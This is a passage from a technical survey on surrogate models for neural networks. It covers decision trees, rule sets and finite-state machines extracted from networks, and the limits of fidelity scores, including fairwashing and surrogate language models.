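Drawing each feature separately ignores the relationships between features. If a hospital's records include sex and pregnancy, independent draws will produce pregnant men. The network will classify these patients even though it saw no examples like them in training, and the tree may use some of its 15 tests to describe those classifications.

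Craven knew about this problem. He decided against sampling evenly from all possible inputs because a small tree often can't match a network everywhere, and it should match best where real examples are likely to occur. His thesis improved the sampling by having TREPAN re-estimate each feature's distribution as the tree grows, using only the training examples that reach a node. It does this only if a statistical test shows that the distribution there differs significantly from the one higher up. After the tree splits on sex, for example, TREPAN no longer generates pregnant men. But it still chooses the first split using the unrealistic sample, and later samples still miss relationships between features that the tree hasn't split on. Craven suggested using real unlabelled data where it exists, such as the many DNA sequences that biologists had not yet characterised.

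The effect can be serious when the training data is unavailable. In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) used random queries to fit a tree to a network that predicts credit-card defaults. The tree contained the rule that a client whose last payment exceeded 373,000 will never default, whatever their payment history. The tree's fidelity was low on the real data, but somebody without that data could not have discovered this.

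Marton and colleagues instead use a second network that takes the first network's weights as input and produces a tree. They train it on thousands of weights from small networks fitted to artificial data. Once trained, it doesn't need to query the first network, but its training rewards trees only for giving the same answers as that network. Although the weights help it guess the first network's function, the tree's tests need not correspond to anything that network computes.

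### Model extraction

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, kept TREPAN's basic plan and changed the sampling. They describe the training data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. Features vary independently within each cluster, but the mixture can capture some of the connections between them. For example, one cluster might consist of young patients with low blood pressure and another of old patients with high blood pressure. For each node, the algorithm draws a fixed number of new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path to that node, labels them with the blackbox model, and picks the single-feature test that best separates the labels.

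They prove that, as the number of samples grows, the extracted tree converges to the tree that the same step-by-step procedure would build with unlimited data. That tree can still differ from the network. If it has 31 nodes and agrees with the network on 90% of inputs, more sampling will bring the extracted tree's agreement to 90% and no further.

They compared their trees with those of CART, a standard tree-learning program, trained on the model's answers to the original examples. They scored the trees by F1, which penalises both missed positives and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, and counted the model's answers as correct. When the model was a neural network, their trees scored 0.956 against CART's 0.949 on breast cancer, 0.997 against 0.964 on skin disease and 0.842 against 0.820 on prostate cancer.

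Bastani and colleagues say that a tree which approximates a model well "mirrors the computation" the model performs, but one of their own experiments makes this hard to accept. They extracted ten trees for a model of diabetes risk and counted how many corresponding nodes tested the same feature at the same threshold. On average, two trees matched at 52% of their nodes with 2,000 samples per node and at 67% with 20,000. An older method scored only 22% and 25%. The measure is strict, because a slightly different threshold counts as a mismatch, but trees with different tests in the same place can't all mirror one computation. The model was also a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and a single tree of 31 nodes doesn't do that.

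*Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) makes a weaker claim, that the tree reflects the model's "statistical properties", and its examples support this. In one, Bastani and colleagues trained a forest to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months and deliberately included the time until it returned as an input. All ten extracted trees used that feature, and six used it for their first test. In another, a forest predicted students' grades, and seven of ten extracted trees used gender. Bastani and colleagues then measured the effect of gender on the forest's own predictions, which averaged 0.49 points out of 20 in those seven cases and 0.25 in the other three. The trees suggested that the forest's predictions depended on gender, and querying the forest confirmed this without assuming that it worked like the tree.

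### Soft decision trees

Ordinary trees struggle with images, since a single pixel says little about which digit a picture shows. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used trees in which every test looks at the whole image. Each internal node i has a learned weight for every pixel and a bias, and sends an image x to the right with probability

p_i(x) = sigmoid(β(w_i·x + b_i))

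where β controls how sharp the decision is. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers, and the tree's output is the set at the leaf with the most probable path. All the weights are trained together by gradient descent, as in a network, rather than one test at a time. An extra penalty during training encourages nodes to send about half their inputs each way, because otherwise some nodes get stuck sending nearly everything in one direction.

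The training targets combine the correct labels with the network's predicted probabilities. The probabilities carry more information than a label alone, for instance that a particular 3 looks somewhat like an 8. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a tree with eight levels reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the labels alone and 96.76% when trained on the combined targets. The network reached 99.21%. The combined targets also raised the tree's accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60% on positions from the game Connect Four, and from 78.0% to 81.0% on a letter-recognition task, still well below the 95.9% reached by the group of networks that supplied the probabilities.

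Frosst and Hinton write that their tree imitates the network's function but "works in a completely different way", and they intend people to use it in place of the network when they need explanations. These explanations are less simple than the word "tree" suggests. The explanation for one MNIST digit consists of eight tests, each with 784 weights. Frosst and Hinton display the weights as pictures, which helps near the bottom of the tree, where a test may only have to separate 3s from 8s. In the Connect Four tree, the first test separated games played around the edges of the board from games played in the centre. This is an interesting observation about the game, but the network may never make that distinction.

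### Trees that replace a controller

Networks can also learn a policy, which is a way of choosing actions, by trying actions and collecting rewards (reinforcement learning). The share of actions on which a tree matches the policy can be a very misleading measure of how well the tree performs. In the cart-pole task, a program moves a cart left and right to balance a pole on it. The 31-node tree from *Interpretability via Model Extraction* chose the same action as the original policy in 86.8% of test states and earned a reward of 190.0 out of 200. CART's tree matched the policy in 83.8% of test states but earned a reward of only 35.6.

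Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed the algorithm VIPER around two causes of this. A tree's mistakes lead to situations that the network would never have got into, so recordings of the network's own games don't cover them. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, records the states it encounters, labels them with the network's actions and trains a new tree on everything collected so far. An older algorithm, DAGGER, does the same. VIPER adds a weight for each state s:

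weight(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

V(s) is the future reward the network can expect from s, and Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect if it takes action a first and then continues as usual. The weight is therefore the reward the network would lose by taking the worst action. In Pong, a computer version of table tennis, the weight is small while the ball is far away and large just before the ball arrives. Training on high-weight states more often makes the tree accurate where a mistake would lose a lot of reward.

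On Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score of 21, while DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. For cart-pole, three nodes were enough. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned slightly less reward than the network (4,014 against 4,189). *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later showed that VIPER's trees are not the smallest possible for their performance.

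The Pong tree cannot follow the same steps as the network because the network receives images of the screen, while the tree receives a few numbers such as the ball's position and velocity. The tree leaves out whatever the network does to find the ball.

Bastani and colleagues wanted a controller they could prove things about. In a simplified Pong, the network played perfectly in 50 test games, and so did a 31-node tree fitted to its answers. An automatic prover then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree moved the paddle back and forth and could miss the ball. The network didn't have this fault. They added one condition to the top of the tree, and the prover confirmed in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. The proof covers only the tree, which gives no way to find other faults the network might have.

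A tree that is easy to verify can still be hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people cannot work through a deep VIPER tree themselves, although a computer can always list the tests behind an action.

### Training a network to resemble a small tree

If small trees fit most networks badly, another option is to train networks that they fit well. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, added a penalty to training:

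total loss = prediction error + λ × average path length

To calculate the path length, Wu and colleagues fitted a decision tree to the network's current answers and counted how many tests an example passes through on average. A larger λ pushes the network harder towards answers that a short tree can reproduce. The path length changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. They therefore trained a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights, and used this smooth estimate instead. The procedure took less than twice as long as training with a standard penalty.

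They tested recurrent networks on records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis and 53,236 patients with HIV, and on speech recordings from 630 people. When the trees had to be short, these networks predicted better than networks with standard penalties on their weights, and usually better than trees learned directly from the data. The trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test examples, depending on the outcome. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) later extended the method to use a separate tree for each region of the input.

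A sepsis specialist examined two of the trees. The one for mechanical ventilation tested measures of breathing, which made sense. The one for death in hospital gave high risks to some young patients without organ failure and low risks to some who had it. Wu and colleagues took this as a clue about variables missing from the data, but it may also be a fault in the tree. The tree for death in hospital had the lowest fidelity, at 81%, so the first check should be whether the network makes the same predictions for those patients.

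Unlike the other methods in this section, the penalty changes the network itself. But it depends only on the network's answers, so networks A and B would receive the same penalty.

### Rewriting a network exactly as a tree

A few methods use the network's internals to build the tree. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, faster than any known method of learning trees from data or queries alone. It assumes that a weighted sum of the network's internal values can show which partial path through the tree an input follows. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) gives a way to convert a network, at least one made of ReLU units, into an exactly equivalent tree without that assumption.

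A ReLU unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, and then it passes on its weighted sum unchanged. Once it is clear which units are on, the rest of the calculation is linear. For a network with one hidden layer,

output = W2·A·W1·x

where W1 and W2 are the weights of the two layers and A is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The tree tests the hidden units one after another, and each leaf contains the linear formula for that combination. In deeper networks, the earlier tests determine which weights to use in the later ones, so every test applies directly to the original input.

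A small example has one input x and two hidden units. Unit 1 computes ReLU(x), unit 2 computes ReLU(x − 1), and the output is unit 1 minus twice unit 2.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 < x ≤ 1 | x |
| on | on | x > 1 | 2 − x |
| off | on | none | 2 − 2x |

The last row is impossible, since x can't be above 1 and below 0, so deleting it from the tree changes no answers. Aytekin did the same with a network of four hidden units that he had trained to compute x². Its tree had 16 leaves, and removing the impossible branches left five, each with a straight line that approximates part of the curve. The dividing points were at −1.16, 0.11, 0.32 and 1, so the network had not learned that x² is symmetric about zero.

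The tree becomes harder to read as the network grows. It has one level per hidden unit and up to 2ⁿ leaves for n units, so a first layer of 64 units can produce 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 billion billion. A network with a curved activation function, such as the sigmoid, would need infinitely many. Jaakkola and Lee found the same relation in the other direction in *Locally Constant Networks*, where M neurons are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves. The network can be so much smaller because it uses the same weights on many branches, while the tree repeats them on each one.

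Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, reduced the computation needed to convert a network into a tree by building only the branches that training examples follow. In tests on small datasets, the running time of their algorithm, RENTT, grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power 1.3 to 1.5, compared with a power of about 19 for an earlier exact method. They estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes, but require up to 630 gigabytes of memory. If a new input switches on a combination of units that never occurred in training, the tree has no branch for it until somebody adds one.

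Even after this pruning, each test can involve every input feature. Monke and colleagues accept that the trees are about as complex as the networks and may be too complicated to understand. They instead use the trees to calculate each feature's contribution to an answer, multiplying the feature's value by its weight in the relevant leaf. LIME and SHAP, which estimate such contributions from a model's answers, often gave different results.

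They also say that the tree has the same "inner" logic as the network. This is partly true, since each test in the tree gives the same result as checking whether one hidden unit is on. But the network computes all the units in a layer at once, while the tree tests them one at a time in an arbitrary order. In the small example, testing x > 1 before x > 0 works just as well. The network also computes its later layers from the results of earlier ones, whereas the tree applies every test to the original input.

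Changing an internal value reveals a larger difference between the tree and the network. At x = 3 the small network outputs −1, and ablating unit 1 (setting it to zero) changes the output to −4. The formula 2 − 2x predicts this, but it is in the row that looked impossible, which pruning removes. The full tree keeps that row, but it predicts the result only because a ReLU unit outputs zero when it is off. If unit 1 is instead set to 0.5, its value at x = 0.5, the network outputs −3.5. The full tree's four leaves give 0, 3, −1 and −4 at x = 3, so none of them predicts this output.

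## What a fidelity score shows and what it misses

Researchers scored nearly all the trees and rule sets described so far by their fidelity, which is how often they agree with the network. This differs from accuracy, which is how often they give the correct answer. Fidelity is still standard, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists studies from 1995 onward that used it.

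Both are averages over a test set, so they can hide a failure on a small group of cases. If a network flags 2% of card payments as fraud, the rule "never flag a payment" has a fidelity of 98%, although it misses every payment the network flags. For unbalanced data like this, *Unifying VXAI* describes calculating fidelity separately for each class. The same rule then scores 100% on the unflagged payments and 0% on the flagged ones.

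### When the network is wrong

A network's mistakes cause a different problem, which Zhou named the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. When the network misclassifies a test case, a rule that gives the network's answer loses accuracy, and a rule that gives the correct answer loses fidelity. In an algorithm Zhou had earlier helped develop, one configuration produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and another did the opposite. The four criteria from the 1995 survey gave no reason to prefer either.

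When there are only two possible answers, the trade-off is exact. Let c be the share of test cases where the rule corrects a mistake by the network, and s the share where the rule is wrong and the network is right. Then

1 − fidelity = c + s

rule's accuracy − network's accuracy = c − s

If a network is right on 90% of cases and a rule is right on 94% of the same cases, the rule must be right on at least 4% of cases where the network is wrong, so its fidelity cannot exceed 96%.

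Zhou separated two aims that the field had confused. Rule extraction *using* neural networks aims for an accurate classifier that people can read, and the network is only a tool for getting it. Zhou would judge those rules by accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims to understand a trained network, and for this aim Zhou would replace accuracy with fidelity.

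Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules corrected 90% of their network's mistakes on the training examples. This is useful if the aim is to classify DNA, but it is a problem if the aim is to understand the network, because the rules contradict the network on cases that somebody studying it would especially want to understand. Zhou concludes that such rules "cannot tell us how the trained network actually works". This goes slightly too far. The rules can't explain the mistakes they correct, but they may still describe the network's large weights correctly while leaving out the small ones.

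The second aim, which Zhou describes as understanding the network's working mechanism, also requires more than fidelity. Low fidelity shows that a rule misdescribes the network somewhere. But the m-of-n rule and the pairs rule both have perfect fidelity to networks A and B, and each rule describes the workings of only one network.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a similar conflict in networks that predict a number instead of a class. The paper uses R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared difference between two sets of values to the variance of the values to be matched. On medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's predictions. Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67. An ordinary linear model fitted straight to the data scored 0.78, so it was a better simple predictor than the surrogate. The size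 of this gap is surprising, since the two linear models should nearly coincide unless the network's errors follow a linear pattern, and Eshbaugh gives no error bars for this result. Still, a score of 0.92 does not show whether the part of the network's output that the surrogate misses is noise or the part that made the network better than a linear model.

### How much agreement accuracy alone produces

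Two classifiers that are usually right will usually agree, even if neither has anything to do with the other. Craven and Shavlik don't give a baseline for this, but one follows from the accuracies they published for TREPAN's trees. If the tree and the network made their errors independently on a task with two classes, they would agree on this share of cases:

expected agreement = a_N × a_R + (1 − a_N) × (1 − a_R)

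Here a_N is the network's accuracy and a_R is the tree's. The first product covers the cases that both get right, and the second covers those that both get wrong. For heart disease, the baseline is 0.845 × 0.818 + 0.155 × 0.182 = 0.719. The published fidelity was 0.941, which is (0.941 − 0.719) / (1 − 0.719), or about 79%, of the way from this baseline to perfect agreement.

| Task | Expected agreement with independent errors | TREPAN's fidelity | Share of the remaining gap closed |
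|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 71.9% | 94.1% | 79% |
| Promoters | 80.5% | 85.7% | 27% |
| Protein coding | 86.5% | 92.4% | 44% |
| Voting | 84.4% | 95.9% | 74% |

The fidelities for heart disease and protein coding are almost the same, but the one for heart disease is much further above its baseline. On promoters, two unrelated classifiers of the same accuracy would have produced most of the agreement.

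Even this baseline is probably too low, because some cases are hard for every classifier. Suppose two classifiers are always right on the easiest 80% of cases and guess independently between two classes on the rest. Each is 90% accurate, so the formula gives 82% agreement, but they agree on 90% of cases, which is all the easy ones and half the hard ones. If the same misleading features lead both to the same errors, they agree even more often.

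A better baseline would be a tree of the same form and size trained only on the correct labels. Craven and Shavlik trained C4.5 trees on the correct labels but didn't publish those trees' fidelity to the networks. The trees' accuracies still limit how high that fidelity could be, because two classifiers' rate of disagreement is at least the difference between their accuracies. On heart disease, C4.5's tree was 13.5 points less accurate than the network, so it agreed with the network on at most 86.5% of cases. TREPAN's tree clearly did better there, though partly because it was more accurate. On the other three tasks the limits are 93.8%, 96.2% and 97.0%, all above TREPAN's fidelity, so an ordinary tree might have agreed with the network just as often.

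Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, give a similar warning. They imagine three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of cases, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%. Judged by fidelity, the second model would look like a better imitation of the third than the first would, although neither the first nor the second was trained to imitate it.

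As a control, they train a second model by the same procedure to imitate a different network, then measure how often it agrees with the first network. In their experiments, the controls often agreed with the first network nearly as well as the models trained to imitate it. Rule extraction could easily use the same check by extracting a tree from another network trained on the same data and measuring that tree's fidelity to the first network.

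### Imitations that fail despite enough capacity

Stanton and colleagues studied knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to match the probabilities that a teacher network gives to each possible answer. The obvious explanation for low fidelity is that the surrogate is too small. To rule this out, the researchers gave some students the same architecture as their teachers, so that at least one setting of the student's weights, the teacher's own, would match the teacher perfectly.

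A small student network trained on handwritten digits, with several hundred thousand extra images, agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a student with the larger ResNet-56 architecture agreed with its teacher on less than 80%, even with 50,000 synthetic images added. When the teacher was a group of five networks, agreement reached 86% with the best of many ways to vary the training images.

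The students failed to match the teacher mainly because training did not find the right weights. They may also have seen too few examples, or the wrong ones, but training them on images that the teacher had never seen helped only slightly. In a test with a smaller architecture, the student agreed with the teacher on only 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Agreement stayed low when the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture, but rose to nearly 100% when they made up 37.5%.

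A readable surrogate faces similar obstacles, and its size is also limited. If a tree disagrees with a network, the learning procedure may have missed a better tree of the same size.

Some of the students were also more accurate than teachers with the same architecture, which would have been impossible if they had copied the teachers exactly. Later studies differ on how agreement relates to accuracy. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), fidelity was again always below 100%, but on small datasets the students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that in language models, a student's performance correlated only weakly with its agreement with the teacher. A student's good performance is therefore poor evidence that it has learned the teacher's function.

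### Inputs unlike the test set

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether agreement holds on new kinds of input. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. To predict the type of a closing bracket, the model must find the most recent bracket still open. The attention head in the second layer does this by comparing a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with a list for each earlier position (the key).

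Friedman and colleagues simplified this head with a common interpretability method, keeping only the few directions in which the queries and keys vary most. They left the rest of the network unchanged. With four dimensions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns from the training set. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's. Replacing each query and key with the nearest of a few typical values had a similar effect. The researchers think these simplifications kept coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and lost finer ones that the network needs for unfamiliar patterns.

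Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, making the network look more accurate than it was. The trained head puts almost all its attention on one earlier position, so the researchers made a version that puts all of it there. This version matched the original on every test except sequences nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version slightly more often.

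Friedman and colleagues found the problem again in four-layer models that predict the next character of Java code. The simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was especially large when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. For those predictions, simplifying one particular head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. More deeply nested Java code caused no visible gap, so new kinds of input don't always reduce agreement. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one head at a time. But each simplified model was otherwise nearly identical to the original, so there is even less reason to expect a separate tree or rule set to match a network on unfamiliar inputs.

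Fidelity can also stay the same while a surrogate's usefulness changes. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using only areas in the middle 80% of incomes, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's R² with the network was about 0.65 for both the middle incomes and the highest tenth, but 0.29 for the lowest tenth. For middle incomes, the surrogate predicted actual prices much less well than the network did. For the highest tenth, it predicted them better than the network did, because the network's predictions had become much worse.

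### The same answers from different features

A surrogate can also match a model's outputs on familiar inputs while using different features. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with a small example. Two features, x1 and x2, are always equal in the data. The model outputs yes when x2 is at least 0, and the explanation outputs yes when x1 is at least 0. Fidelity is 100%, yet the explanation omits the only feature the model uses. Only an input where exactly one of x1 and x2 is negative would reveal the difference, and the data contains none. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove more generally that an explanation can omit a feature with little loss of fidelity if the remaining features are enough to reconstruct the omitted one well.

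They then tested whether such explanations mislead people. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States to build a model that predicts who will flee or commit another crime. The model used race and gender but ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates. They produced three rule sets that imitate the model, and showed each of 41 law students either the model itself or one of the rule sets. The students then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

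| What the students saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| First rule set | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second rule set | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third rule set | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the differences are very large. The students had even read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Six other students could explore several explanations of the same model, for example by asking for separate rules for each race, and only one trusted the model.

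Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated the search for flattering explanations. They define fairwashing as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. Their program, LaundryML, looks for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness is the gap between two groups in how often they receive the positive prediction. A larger β favors a smaller gap, and a larger λ favors a shorter list.

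On census data, a random forest predicted who earns over $50,000, with a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. LaundryML found a rule list with a gap of only 5.8 points and a fidelity of 90.8%. On criminal records from Florida, the gap between racial groups fell from 17 points to 8, but fidelity was only 74.8%. A fidelity that low ought to make an auditor suspicious, but the census result would be harder to challenge. If the two groups are the same size, changing the predictions for 3.6% of people is enough to narrow the gap by 7.2 points, and a rule list with 90.8% fidelity disagrees with the forest on 9.2% of people.

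Explanations for single decisions leave even more room for misleading rules, because the rules only have to match one person's outcome. Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on 2,634 women who had received unfavourable predictions, choosing cases where the forest was noticeably unfair among people similar to each woman. For every woman, LaundryML found a rule list that gave the same prediction and had no unfairness gap.

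*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) later showed that these explanations can also fit decisions about new people and transfer from one model to another. Both properties make fairwashing harder to detect. The paper proposes measuring how much unfairness varies among all high-fidelity explanations. If it varies widely, a high-fidelity explanation is weak evidence of whether the model is fair.

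A high fidelity score can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) reports two rules for breast cancer that differ only in whether they use a tumour's radius or its perimeter. Of the patients who fit at least one rule, 98.4% fit both. *ReasonX* (2026) fits a three-level tree to a large ensemble of trees with 92.1% fidelity. It then calls the small tree "alias the XGB model" and reports that this model uses education in a case where a tree trained on the true labels uses age. The fidelity score can't show that the ensemble uses education, because such a small tree tests few features and may use one as a substitute for another.

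### When one language model stands in for another

Outside researchers usually can't see inside commercial language models, so they study surrogates and hope that the findings carry over. These surrogates are other large models with public weights, which nobody fitted to the commercial ones. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared eleven models released in 2024 and 2025 on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They measured each model's preference for "yes" as the logarithm of its probability for "yes" minus the logarithm for "no". They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in preference, which shows how much the model depended on that sentence.

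Models that agree on an answer often rely on different parts of the text to reach it. Chlenski and colleagues found that, for a typical pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.718 between their preferences, 0.451 between the effects of deleting sentences, and 0.168 between the effects of deleting single words.

But much of the difference between 0.718 and 0.451 has the same source as TREPAN's baseline agreement. Accurate models all lean towards "yes" when "yes" is correct, and this agreement on answers made the models look more alike than they were. The two correlations were 0.498 and 0.428 among questions where the correct answer was "yes", and 0.407 and 0.429 where it was "no". Among the questions that both models answered correctly, the effects of deletion matched better than the preferences did, although selecting those questions also leaves less variation in the preferences.

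Comparing the models' internals was no better a guide to which sentences affected their answers. The models' attention patterns matched closely, with a typical squared correlation of 0.904, but one model's attention pattern explained only about 0.2% of the variation in how much each sentence affected another model's answer.

A surrogate can still be useful if users can tell when to rely on it. Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence mattered most to OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method based on shared words. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right 47% of the time.

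### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against using separate explanations for decisions in areas such as medicine and criminal justice. An explanation that reproduced everything the model computes could replace the model, so if the model is still needed, its explanation is wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten, and users can't tell which ones.

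Rudin accepts that this doesn't apply to a model with a readable equivalent, since such a model is already interpretable. Network A, which computes "at least two of the three", is an example. An explanation can also be exact without being readable. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest has an equivalent single tree of minimal size. This tree may still be too large to read, and checking whether a given tree matches a forest is NP-hard.

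Approximations do make the errors that Rudin describes. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) tested LIME, which fits a simple model around one case at a time, among other methods. It checked whether the conditions in an explanation for a positive decision also covered people with a negative one. LIME's false positive rates on three credit datasets were 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%. The rate was always zero for explanations taken directly from the model's own rules.

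Rudin's other objection is that an explanation can match almost every prediction and still use completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS appears not to be linear, so it may depend on race only through those correlations. The linear model may therefore have used a feature that COMPAS doesn't, whereas the bail explanations left out features that the model did use. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

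Rudin prefers to use readable models from the start. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. Readable models work best for data with a few meaningful features. Rudin says interpretability is much harder to define for images, although some forms are possible without losing accuracy.

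*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) accepts that a fully accurate explanation of a complex model would be as opaque as the model, and that a simpler one must be partly false. Scientific models also simplify, but they still help people understand the world when researchers check them and state their limits. In medicine, critics go further than Rudin's first point and call post-hoc explanations rationalisations that only seem to provide understanding. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes how widespread this pessimism has become and then answers it.

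*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting the region where a surrogate is meant to apply, the share of test cases where it fits acceptably, and the regions where it is unreliable. A test set can also give an upper bound on how often a rule disagrees with the network. If the two agree on all of 300 randomly chosen cases, the true rate of disagreement is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a rate of 1% or more would produce 300 agreements in a row less than 5% of the time. The bound holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the sample.

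A bound like this largely answers Rudin's first objection, since users know how often to expect an error, even if they don't know where. It doesn't answer the second, because the rules that 88% of students found convincing in the bail study would still leave out race and gender, even with an accurate bound on how often they disagree with the model.

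## Finite-state machines taken from recurrent networks

A state machine taken from a recurrent network implies something definite about the network's hidden units, unlike a tree fitted to the network's answers. The machine and the network both process a string one symbol at a time and keep a record of earlier symbols, the machine in its current state and the network in its hidden activations. If the machine describes the network, those activations must fall into groups that correspond to the machine's states, and each symbol must move the network from group to group as the machine predicts.

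A recurrent network feeds its hidden activations back into itself. In the simple version that Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, describe, the update for each symbol is

new h = tanh(U·h + V·x)

where h is the list of hidden activations, x encodes the next symbol, U and V are tables of weights, and tanh squeezes every result into the range from −1 to 1. When the string ends, an output unit reads h and answers yes or no.

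A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a state machine with a finite number of states. It has a start state, exactly one next state for each combination of state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. It accepts a string if it finishes in an accepting state. The DFA below starts in state 1 and accepts every string of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row.

| State | String so far | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting |
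|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty, or ends in 1 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | ends in a single 0 | 3 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | ends in two 0s | 4 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | has contained 000 | 4 | 4 | no |

A language here means a set of strings, and the regular languages are those that a DFA can recognise. The language in this example is the fourth of seven small ones that Tomita published in 1982, which are still a standard test. Every regular language has a single smallest DFA, in which, for any two states, some continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other. For example, states 2 and 3 both accept, but one more 0 leads from state 2 to an accepting state and from state 3 to a rejecting one.

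### Dividing the activations into boxes

Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, divided the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. With N units this gives qᴺ boxes, and each box that the network enters becomes a state of the machine. The search starts from the box that contains the network's initial activations, feeds in each possible symbol and records a transition to the box that comes next. It repeats this from each new box, using the activations with which the network first entered it, until it finds no new boxes. A standard algorithm then merges redundant states without changing the language the machine accepts.

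The number of possible boxes is large, but the search usually visits few of them. A bigger difficulty is that different values of q give different machines. Giles and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 strings from the language of a ten-state DFA, which a program had generated at random and they had not looked at. Some values of q produced machines with more than 100 states, but the same ten-state machine appeared for several values and in two networks. They correctly guessed that this recurring machine was the right one. It made no errors on strings of any length, although the networks misclassified up to about 1% of strings of up to 15 symbols.

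In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) tested this preference for small machines on 25 networks for each of five training sets. They extracted machines with q from 2 to 10 and kept those that classified every training string correctly. The table gives average error rates on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each.

| Training strings | Networks | Smallest machines | Other machines |
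|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

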